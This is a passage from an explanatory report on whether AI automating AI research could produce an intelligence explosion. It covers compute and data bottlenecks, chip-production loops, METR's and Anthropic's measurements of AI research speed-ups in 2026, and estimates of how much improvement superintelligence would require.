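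More recent figures suggest that experiments and other preparatory work take most of a developer's research budget. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Epoch AI (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimated that 9.6 percent of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, or roughly $500 million out of $5 billion, went to final training runs, which produced the models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Final training runs took 12.3 percent of the estimated spending at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax.

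These are shares of money, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so the share of computation that went to experiments and other preparation is probably somewhat smaller. The figures also don't correct Whitfill and Wu's estimates, because a ratio that was wrong by the same factor every year would leave σ unchanged, and one year of data from OpenAI isn't enough to tell whether the ratio changed. But they make the objection harder to dismiss, because companies that employ some of the world's best-paid researchers still chose to spend several times as much on compute for finding out what works as on compute for training the models they released.

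### Whether small experiments are enough

Whitfill and Wu's two models differ on whether researchers can learn what they need from experiments on AI models much smaller than the latest ones. Eth and Davidson think such experiments would often be enough. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. AI researchers could also check an experiment for bugs before running it, think harder about which ideas to test, and stop a run as soon as the result was clear. They could shift to working on prompts and scaffolds, which need little compute to test.

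Eth and Davidson add that better algorithms let experiments use less compute. If a model like GPT-3 could be trained on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments of that size. This helps only if experiments on a model like GPT-3 are still informative about the latest models. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for the experiment and the full training run by the same proportion, so the number of full-sized experiments a developer can run stays the same. Getting better at extrapolating from small runs to large ones increases the number of useful experiments. If runs at a thousandth of full size are informative enough, the same chips can run a thousand times as many. For this to sustain an acceleration, AI systems would have to keep getting better at extrapolating.

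Extrapolation has failed before in language model research. In 2020, Kaplan and others at OpenAI published a rule for dividing training compute between a bigger model and more training data. Later work found that the rule gave too little weight to data, partly because the experiments behind it were too small. In 2022, a team at DeepMind published a better rule, known as Chinchilla. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* calculates that the correction improved efficiency by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 levels of compute, but that the two rules performed similarly at the scales Kaplan had tested.

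The same paper gives evidence that many of the largest gains depend on scale. Its experiments removed modern improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most individual changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes since the LSTM, including the transformer itself, together reduced it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying their separate effects would have predicted 21.7.

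The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the size of the training run, from about eightfold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. Extrapolating the curves gives a 77-fold advantage at 2017 training budgets, and at 2023 budgets even an older version of the transformer would have had a 352-fold advantage. In total, the paper accounts for a 3,360-fold gain at 2023 budgets, with 88 percent of it, on a logarithmic scale, coming from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction. For a training run of only 10^16 arithmetic operations, which is tiny by today's standards, the gain might be just 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would give over ten years.

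If this is right, some of what looked like algorithmic progress came from growth in compute, which made old discoveries more valuable. The paper illustrates this with a series of increasingly large transformers that all use the same algorithm. Their efficiency grows by about 63 percent a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against a simpler transformer. An estimate of the return to research that attributes all of the measured growth to researchers is therefore too high for a world in which compute stays fixed.

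Eth and Davidson raise the related worry that each increase in compute may have given researchers new, easily discovered algorithms that work only at the larger scale. If so, researchers would stop getting these easy discoveries if hardware stayed fixed.

However, the 352-fold figure is extrapolated far beyond the scale of the experiments. The largest transformer tested had 29 million parameters, the numbers a model learns, while leading models have many billions, so a small error in the measured slopes would change the figure considerably. Better tuning might also have helped the LSTM. The experiments only cover innovations up to 2023, before models that reason at length.

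Gains that grow with scale can still be visible at small scale. The transformer was already about eight times as efficient in the small runs, so an experimenter with few chips would have noticed it. Fixed compute would have stopped its advantage from growing, but a developer with today's chips could still gain a great deal from another discovery of that kind. A discovery that helped only in large runs would be harder to find. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cautions that historical questions like these are easier to study than the one that matters most, which is whether algorithms would keep improving quickly with total compute held constant.

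### Enough chips to run the researchers

Inference compute can also be scarce, which would limit how much work the AI researchers can do. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, studies this limit and leaves out experimental and training compute. Unlike Jones's equation, his model distinguishes improvements in capability from improvements in efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research AI produces on those tasks per unit of inference compute.

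AI's efficiency and capability both have to improve fast enough to keep limited compute from slowing the loop. If only efficiency improves, AI does its existing tasks with less and less compute, but people remain the bottleneck on the rest. Gains in capability alone would spread the same chips over more and more tasks, without increasing the total amount of AI labour.

Tadepalli expresses this as two returns, both of which must exceed 1 for growth to keep accelerating:

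efficiency return = λη/β

capability return = λμ/((1−σ)β)

In this model, a 1 percent improvement in AI technology raises efficiency by η percent and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ percent. How well one research task can substitute for another is measured by σ, which is below 1, so the tasks left to people limit output. With σ at its central value of 0.61, unlimited AI labour could raise research output only about sixfold if people still had to do half of the tasks, but about 370-fold if they had to do a tenth.

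He estimates capability from METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete, a length that doubled every 131 days from 2023. From these measurements and the range of task lengths in METR's tests, he calculates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that AI could not yet do. He attributes just under half of the growth in task length to better software and the rest to more compute. This gives a capability return of 3.45.

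He estimates efficiency growth mainly from the decline in the inference compute that models need to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science. Combined with three estimates from training, this suggests that efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year. Research staff at the leading companies grew about 2.4-fold a year, so the efficiency return is 1.07, barely above the threshold.

Tadepalli then drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times. Growth kept accelerating in 49 percent of the draws. In 37 percent, only the efficiency return was too low to sustain this, in 7 percent only the capability return was, and in the other 7 percent both were. The efficiency return was the lower of the two in 80 percent of draws. He warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, since it reflects the ranges he chose. He is more confident that efficiency is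 the more likely bottleneck, because that result does not depend on whether either return exceeds 1.

The efficiency return is probably too high for a world with fixed compute, because Tadepalli divides by the growth in staff alone, while the companies' experimental compute was also growing. If total research effort tripled each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the same growth in efficiency would give a return of only 0.84. The capability return would be 2.7, still well above 1. This calculation is rough, but it supports the same conclusion as the simulation. AI systems that can do every research task may arrive well before there are enough chips to run as many of them as it would take to keep progress accelerating.

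The rate of efficiency growth is also the most useful input to measure, because learning it exactly would remove 45 percent of the model's uncertainty about whether growth accelerates, more than learning all the other inputs together. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth.

### Better algorithms or better data

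Most of these estimates credit any progress that compute cannot explain to researchers inventing algorithms. The AI researcher Beren Millidge disputes this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). His main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model whose architecture and training setup he calls practically identical to those of Meta's older Llama 2. Qwen3 is much better, and he attributes almost all of the difference to its training data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, whereas Qwen3 was also trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and questions like those in the tests used to judge models.

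Much of the best data comes from people. Millidge describes companies paying doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and record their reasoning, and building exact copies of popular websites for AI agents to practise on. He put the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell such data, at around $1 billion each, and thought most of it came from the large AI developers. He takes the need for so much tailored data as a sign that the models lack some essential ability to learn, and this made him expect AGI somewhat later. He also doubts that covering human skills one at a time would suddenly lead to superintelligence.

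He calls his evidence "theoretically just vibes", meaning experience rather than measurement. Like Ho and Whitfill, he proposes testing old and new methods on old and new data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* partly supports him. It cites a large comparison in which the best data set made training ten times more efficient, while most older web data sets were within a factor of three of one another. These gains are meaningful but much smaller than those the paper attributes to the transformer. However, the comparison covers only pretraining data, so it would miss most of the material that experts write for later stages of training. Epoch AI avoids part of the dispute by counting better data as software progress, and considers "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer.

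If Millidge is right, past progress came partly from an input that does not speed up when AI takes over the research. Suppose a developer releases a better model every year and spends two months of that year collecting examples from experts. If AI makes everything else ten times faster, the other ten months shrink to one, but collecting the examples still takes two. The whole cycle then takes three months, so it is only four times as fast.

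AI systems can replace some of these experts. They can generate mathematics and programming problems and check the answers automatically, and Qwen3's developers already used synthetic data in a similar way. AI systems would find it harder to produce good data for work that only an experienced person can judge. Cunningham and colleagues also cite Ho and colleagues for the view that most algorithmic progress lets developers get more out of the same data. If so, data would be less likely to become a bottleneck. A shortage of expert data seems more likely to slow progress in medicine or law than in AI research, where an AI system can test many of its own results. Slower progress in those fields could still delay superintelligence, which would need those abilities too.

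### More and better chips

Assuming fixed compute helps isolate the effect of software, but developers would probably keep buying chips, and AI could help design and make them. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three loops. In the software loop, AI improves a model's algorithms, data and other software. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the research and design work of semiconductor companies. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build and run the chip factories and mine the raw materials.

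They expect the loops to start in that order and then run at the same time. Software comes first because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies have their own records of it to train on. Chip research involves more varied tasks and physical experiments, and much of its knowledge passes from master to apprentice. Making chips also requires advanced robots.

| Loop | Main delay in each round | Chance that this loop alone accelerates progress | Chance together with the earlier loops |
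|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 3 months, to train a new model | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| Chip technology | many months, to put new technology into factories and make enough chips | 65 percent | 75 percent |
| Chip production | years, to build new factories | 80 percent | 90 percent |

The percentages are judgements that don't account for regulation, conflict or other human obstacles. The slower loops are rated more likely to accelerate because hardware research has had a high return, and because twice as many robots can build twice as many factories, at least until raw materials run short. If a lack of compute stops the software loop, better chips and then more chips could still lead to an explosion, but it would take longer to start.

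Even a much better chip design would take time to help. Factories can start making a new design within weeks, but Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate that it takes about 12 months to produce as many chips as already exist. A developer could equip its largest training runs sooner by giving them a bigger share of the new chips. The delays might also shrink as AI finds faster ways to build and refit factories.

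In another loop, more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and research, which lead to more capable AI. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson and colleagues find that growth becomes explosive if this loop and the feedback between fields of research together overcome diminishing returns. Bottlenecks do not change this result as long as AI takes over tasks fast enough. Both kinds of feedback contribute to the singularity that their simulation reaches within six years.

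The supply of chips limits how fast the revenue loop can run. Money can buy chips from existing factories within months, but once those factories are at full capacity, making more chips requires new ones, which take years to build. Spending also cannot keep doubling for long. Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year and thinks a faster build-up of compute would need dramatic changes in the economy. Six more doublings would bring annual spending to about $64 trillion, over half of a $100 trillion world economy, so the economy would have to grow enormously too.

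Ordinary growth in chips could shorten the gap even without an intelligence explosion. If algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling each year, a thousandfold gain takes 6.3 years on fixed compute. If the stock of chips also doubles each year, and doubling compute helps as much as doubling efficiency, the same gain takes 3.9 years. For the gain to take only one year, efficiency would have to grow 500-fold while the stock of chips doubled, so a gap of months would still depend almost entirely on software.

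## How much AI speeds up AI research in 2026

AI systems already do part of this software work, and by 2026 their developers were publishing figures on how much. The figures measure four things that people often confuse:

- Share of code: how much of a developer's new code AI writes.
- Task speed-up: how much faster someone finishes a particular piece of work with AI's help.
- Research speed-up: how much faster the developer's models improve as a result.
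- Self-sustaining acceleration: progress whose growth rate would keep rising even if human labour and compute stayed fixed.

AI can write most of the code without speeding up research much. Suppose a project takes ten weeks: two for writing code, five for running experiments, and three for choosing the experiments and interpreting the results. If AI writes 90 percent of the code and makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes 8.2 weeks, so research is only about 1.2 times as fast. This speed-up can't sustain itself, because the coding now takes one working day and a better coding model can save at most that day. The researchers could use the time they save to start a second project, but it would need chips for its own experiments.

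### Code and individual tasks

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the company's model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure covers only production code that the company can trace to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90 percent or more, but their estimates include scripts and experimental code.

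The typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. Some of the extra code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for instance, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years, but that does not mean they advanced Anthropic's research by four years.

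Anthropic has already run into the problem in the ten-week example. Claude produced so much code that the people reviewing it became a bottleneck. Computer scientists call this problem Amdahl's law: the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole.

Claude's results on single tasks are more impressive. Anthropic asks each model it releases to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. However, the 52-fold gain is in the speed of the code, not the speed of research, and Anthropic warns that it depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves.

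Anthropic has also let Claude agents run an open-ended project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weaker model's performance and the performance the stronger model reaches when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

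A model's ability to choose what to work on is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and had various models suggest what to do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for the best model of November 2025. But in another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20 percent of the time.

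A newer figure from Anthropic covers whole pieces of research. In September, Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that the company had put this share at under 1 percent in February. Claude still does this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The rise is striking, but it doesn't measure how much Claude speeds up research. If Claude leads the quarter of the work that matters least, Anthropic's models may improve only slightly faster.

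### Why researchers probably overestimate the gain

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic finds this plausible but expects the true gain was somewhat smaller.

One reason for doubt is that people are bad at judging their own productivity. Anthropic itself cites METR's research on how developers can overestimate AI's help. A METR study, also cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that early-2025 AI tools made experienced open-source developers less productive. In a METR survey from early 2026, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, well below fourfold, though they were not all using Anthropic's best model.

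METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which relied on a different staff survey about what the model could do. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. The March poll had a larger sample, but respondents still had to imagine how much they would have done without AI.

Even if every respondent were right, a fourfold gain would also overstate the effect on research, because better assistants don't add chips for experiments. If compute has two thirds of the weight in research, as in Ho and Whitfill's estimate for OpenAI, and σ is 1, four times as much labour multiplies research effort by only 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. If λ is also 0.5, because researchers duplicate work, progress is only about 1.3 times as fast.

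### What AI agents add on their own

An outside test by METR (2026) compares how much improvement people and AI agents produce for the same money, so it doesn't rely on self-reports. The agent produces more than people up to a budget that METR calls the agent's expenditure horizon, beyond which people produce more. Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model would explain such a limit.

METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that contributors had cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, in 82 steps. The model is tiny by commercial standards, but the contest has produced at least one method that developers have since widely adopted, the Muon optimizer.

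To estimate the cost of human work, METR interviewed two prolific contributors and asked an AI model to judge how much effort each recent improvement had taken. Both methods gave about 16 hours for each 1 percent of extra speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour, though METR stresses that the estimate is very uncertain. Most of the contributors' time had gone into ideas that failed.

The agents started from the contest's 78th record, about 86 seconds, and could spend around $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR retested the programs. GPT-5.5 improved on the record by about 1 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5 percent. At METR's price, $10,000 of human labour would have produced an improvement of about 4 percent. The agents' horizons ranged from nothing to about $3,300, compared with an estimated $250,000 of human work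 on the contest.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents because experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs, while the $2,500 covers only people's labour. METR thinks a more efficient set-up would have made the same gains much cheaper, but probably not larger. METR also could not rule out that OpenAI or Anthropic had trained their models on this contest, which would have made the agents look better than they would on an unfamiliar problem.

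Anthropic and METR both tested how much faster AI could make training code, and the gain was 52-fold in Anthropic's test but 1.5 percent in METR's. The models were different, but the starting points probably matter more. METR's test started from NanoGPT code that contributors had already made more than thirty times faster, so few easy improvements remained. A leading developer's own code probably has few left too, since experts have worked on it for years.

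METR's result is still only weak evidence about research in late 2026. The agents worked alone, whereas researchers usually direct them and choose among their ideas. The contest's maintainer judged that about 70 percent of the better models' changes could go into the project, so they would have been of some use to a person who filtered them. METR also didn't test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, which were newer than the models it used.

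### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

Another approach is to measure whether the models themselves are improving faster. Epoch AI combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic keeps its own version. The most detailed outside study of such data is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

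METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the index, growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

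Only the part of this acceleration that AI caused counts as AI speeding up research. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other factors had probably contributed to its start in late 2025. If AI accounts for that share of the rise from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that training compute had not begun to grow faster. If so, software progress must have sped up by more than overall progress did. For example, if growth in training compute produced half of the earlier progress and continued at the same pace, software progress would have had to become 2.8 times as fast to make overall progress 1.9 times as fast. If software efficiency had been tripling every year, a thousandfold gain at the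 new pace would take about 2.2 years instead of 6.3, without any further acceleration.

Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains than METR measured. In informal polls and interviews, those using the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Overestimation may explain part of the difference between 12 and 2, but scarce compute could explain much of it. If labour has one third of the weight in research effort, 12 times as much labour raises that effort only about 2.3 times.

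The faster progress has rival explanations. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to models that reason at length before answering. Such models first appeared during METR's baseline period, so their arrival alone can't easily explain a further speed-up after October 2025. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggested that Anthropic might have caught up with its rivals or made one unusually large increase in training compute. METR's compute data are evidence against the large compute increase, but not against Anthropic having caught up.

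It remains a serious possibility that Anthropic was catching up with other developers, because the acceleration is only 1.4 times when METR includes models from every developer. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* also reports METR's cautions that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check, and that growth in the baseline period may have been unusually slow.

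Outsiders can't fully check the assessment. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removals in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI was speeding up research, but said it was hard to tell by how much.

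Anthropic's own published estimates had been lower. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the company's report on Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. A later report on a Haiku model put it at about 1.7, and including unreleased models raised the estimate to METR's 1.9. Estimates based on public models therefore lagged behind the pace inside the company. METR also found that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

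AI was probably making Anthropic's models improve noticeably faster by late 2026, perhaps by half or more. A full doubling is less certain because there are doubts about the baseline and other developers accelerated less. All of this evidence comes from one company and from tasks that computers can easily score.

### Whether the acceleration could sustain itself

A doubled pace doesn't show that the acceleration will continue by itself. Developers are also adding staff and chips, and AI's contribution could be a one-time gain, after which progress continues at twice the old pace. The Indian Express quotes METR as seeing no evidence of significant bottlenecks to further progress, but that doesn't show that each gain is large enough to produce the next.

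To test this, Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of each link in the loop. In their model, growth keeps accelerating on fixed compute if:

(return to research) × (gain in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points gained from efficiency) > 1

They estimate from Epoch AI's data that a 1 percent increase in training compute adds about 0.065 points to a model's ECI score, and they assume that a 1 percent gain in efficiency has the same effect. They also estimate the return to research at 1, which implies that growth keeps accelerating if a 0.065-point gain raises research effort by more than 1 percent, or about 15 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so to meet that condition, adopting it would have had to make Anthropic's research more than about 15 percent more productive.

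To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which scores 16 points lower on the index. Studies at that time did not clearly show that AI helped engineers. If AI has since made researchers four times as productive, each point raised productivity by about 9 percent (1.09^16 ≈ 4). Since 9 percent is below 15 percent, they conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it seemed to be getting stronger.

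This conclusion depends on how fast algorithms are improving. The table shows the effect, still assuming that research effort triples every year.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Return to research | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point | Total gain needed over 16 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18 percent | 19 times |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15 percent | 12 times |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7 percent | 3.2 times |

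If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Anson Ho estimated in 2026, 9 percent is above the threshold and the conclusion reverses. The tenfold estimate relies on uncertain compute data, but it arguably suits this calculation better than the threefold one because it includes gains from fine-tuning, which also raise ECI scores.

The fourfold productivity gain is probably an even weaker part of the calculation. If labour has a third of the weight in research, a fourfold gain in labour productivity adds about 3 percent to research effort per point, which is too little in every row. A twofold gain, the top of the range in METR's survey, would add about 4 percent per point even if labour were the only input. So the conclusion changes only if someone accepts both the fastest estimate of efficiency growth and the staff's own estimate of their productivity.

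Research effort may also be growing faster than the table assumes. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used by its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues assume that inference is still a small part of research spending. If its share is now large, the same growth in efficiency implies a lower return and a higher threshold.

METR's assessment allows a rough check that does not depend on what staff say about their productivity. This check again assumes that half of the earlier progress came from more training compute, whose growth did not speed up. AI's share of the acceleration then implies that AI made software progress about 2.4 times as fast. This requires 2.4 times the research effort if λ is 1, or about 6 times if λ is 0.5. Spread over 16 points, these come to about 6 and 11 percent per point. Both are below 15 percent,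 but only the first is below 7 percent. Anthropic's unreleased models are probably more than 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which would lower both figures.

In a note on their paper, Whitfill and Cunningham call its calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. An average over 16 points could also hide a recent change. Early models gave researchers little help, so each of the latest points may be adding much more than the first ones.

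The staff's reports fit that possibility. Their estimated productivity doubled between Mythos 5 and the newer internal model. If this means that research effort also doubled, the increase would exceed the 15 percent threshold if the newer model scored less than about 4.5 points higher than Mythos 5. If labour has only a third of the weight, the newer model would have to score less than about 1.5 points higher.

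## How much improvement superintelligence would require

Even a self-sustaining loop would need time to reach superintelligence, and the more improvement that requires, the longer it would take. The thousandfold efficiency gain in the earlier examples was only an illustration. Nobody has measured the gap between AGI and superintelligence, and researchers have no agreed unit for it.

Ord uses chess to show why the unit of measurement matters. In Elo, the usual rating system, a 400-point lead means odds of winning of about ten to one. Suppose an engine starts level with the human champion and gains 100 points a year. After 4, 8 and 12 years it leads by 400, 800 and 1,200 points, which is linear growth. Its odds are then 10 to 1, 100 to 1 and 1,000 to 1, which is exponential growth. Its share of wins, ignoring draws, rises from 50 percent to 91, 99 and 99.9 percent, so by this measure it has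 almost stopped improving. Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, so papers that call progress in chess linear could equally call it exponential.

The choice of scale doesn't change when the engine first wins 99 games in a hundred, but it does matter if someone defines the target as a multiple. A machine "twice as good" as a champion rated 2,800 would need a rating of 5,600 if that means twice the rating, but only about 2,920 if it means odds of two to one.

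Chess players at least agree that the aim is to win, but researchers who measure general intelligence test many abilities and have to decide how much weight to give each. Ord also cites a 2019 paper by Chollet, who argues that intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently. On this view, an AI system that learns to diagnose a disease from a thousand cases is more intelligent than one that needs a million, even if they become equally accurate.

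### More researchers or better ones

If a million copies of an AI system each did research about as well as a skilled human but thought 30 times as fast, together they would do the work of 30 million researchers. Each copy would get through a year's thinking in 12 days, but none would be cleverer than a skilled human.

This population probably meets the standard in *From AGI to ASI*, which requires a superintelligence to be more capable than large organisations of humans, since no organisation employs 30 million researchers. It probably fails the standard in *AI 2027*, which requires a superintelligence to far outperform the best professional at every cognitive task. Numbers and speed help most when a task divides into parts, or when the copies can try many answers and check which one works. They help less when nobody in the population can recognise the right answer, just as a million club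 players voting on chess moves could all overlook the same winning sacrifice.

A developer with enough chips could start a million copies of the first AGI soon after building it. If that population counts as a superintelligence, the gap could be close to zero. On the definition used here, it probably doesn't count, because no copy is far better than the best humans. The gap would then last until the copies invent something better than themselves.

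The growth equation from the earlier sections describes a population like this one, because efficiency gains add only AI labour of the same quality. Ord says actually modelling an intelligence explosion remains an important gap in the research.

### Turning efficiency into ability

In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research tries to estimate how gains in software efficiency would affect the abilities of AI systems as well as their number. He guesses that each tenfold gain could bring three times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed and a 20-fold improvement in rank among human professionals. Moving from the 1,000th best software engineer to the 100th best is a tenfold improvement in rank. For improvements beyond first place, he suggests imagining the best engineer from ten Earths, then from a hundred.

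He starts with AI that has fully automated AI research. He guesses that a company could then run about 20,000 copies at 50 times human speed, each roughly as good as the tenth-best human AI researcher. If the company goes as fast as possible, he expects about a millionfold gain in the first year. The company could then run 20 million copies at 200 times human speed, each far better than any human researcher. That is the labour of four billion people.

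Greenblatt prefers to measure ability in standard deviations because rank seems to understate how far AI can surpass people. He thinks the best Go program developers could build now, using about as much training compute as a large language model, would easily beat the best human from a billion Earths. He estimates that each tenfold gain adds about 1.2 standard deviations, so a millionfold gain would take AI from slightly below the best human to about 6 standard deviations above the best human. That lead would be larger than the gap between the median and the best person in a profession of two million people, which is about 5 standard deviations.

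This conversion allows a rough comparison of endpoints. The table starts from Greenblatt's estimate that the first AI to automate AI research would be 1 standard deviation below the best humans in other research fields. As in the earlier examples, efficiency was tripling each year before automation, which makes research ten times faster at the start.

| Target, in standard deviations above the best human | Software gain needed | Time if p is 0.8 | Time if p is 1 | Time if p is 1.2 |
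|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 300 times | 12 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| 6 | about 680,000 times | 6.2 years | 15 months | 5 months |
| 10 | about 1.5 billion times | 31 years | 23 months | 5 months |

The last row is roughly the *AI 2027* standard, because twice the distance from the median professional to the best one is 10 standard deviations. The choice of endpoint barely matters if growth accelerates, but if growth slows down, a different endpoint can lengthen the gap from one year to three decades. The starting point also matters, because an AGI only as good as the median professional would begin about 4 standard deviations lower, which multiplies the required gain by about 2,000.

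These estimates depend on the figure of 1.2, which has little evidence behind it. Greenblatt compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on exams that people also take. GPT-4 had perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute, and its lead ranged from 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT to 1.9 in calculus. The relation between human brain size and IQ suggests a much larger effect, perhaps 2 to 6 standard deviations for each tenfold gain. The last row of the table would require a hundred-billionfold improvement at 1 standard deviation per tenfold gain, but only about a 70-fold improvement at 6.

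Exams are also a poor guide to ability beyond the human range, because people wrote the questions and already know the answers. Greenblatt calls the post more speculative and confusing than his usual work. He says that in some fields, being 6 standard deviations better than the best human might not make a system much more effective. The best AI researchers seem to achieve far more than typical ones, which suggests that greater ability would keep improving results in that field for a while. But he thinks the benefits could plausibly shrink soon after AI surpasses people.

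### Skills the loop does not need

A system could be far better than any human at mathematics and programming but only as persuasive as a good salesperson and only as good at planning laboratory experiments as a competent scientist. It would be an AGI, because it matches skilled humans at its weaker tasks, but not yet a superintelligence. If it reached this point six months after AGI and its other skills took four more years to reach the same level, the gap would be four and a half years, though someone who counted only mathematics and programming would report six months.

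A system worse than a skilled human at persuasion and laboratory work might not count as an AGI. The fastest period of self-improvement could then end before AI reached human level, which is when the gap to superintelligence starts.

Cunningham and colleagues show how such an uneven system could arise. They separate narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which matter for the rest of the economy. The self-improvement loop needs only the narrow ones. Broad capabilities also benefit from better algorithms, but that benefit may shrink as other things become scarce. In their model, growth in broad capabilities keeps accelerating only if:

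p + s > 1

Here s describes how the effect of efficiency on broad capabilities changes as efficiency rises. If s is −0.3, each doubling of efficiency makes the next gain about 19 percent less useful for broad capabilities. If p is 1.2, p + s is 0.9. By the time efficiency has risen a thousandfold, algorithms are improving four times as fast as at the start, but broad capabilities are improving only half as fast as they were.

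One reason to expect a negative s is that many skills depend on data from people or on physical experiments. Another is that some work is hard to check. Developers have made much of their recent progress by training models on tasks that a computer can score, such as mathematics and programming. Ord doubts that current methods could train models to master tasks with no clear way to score the result, even with unlimited effective compute. A negotiator, for instance, may learn only years later whether a deal was good, and each deal gives only one example to learn from.

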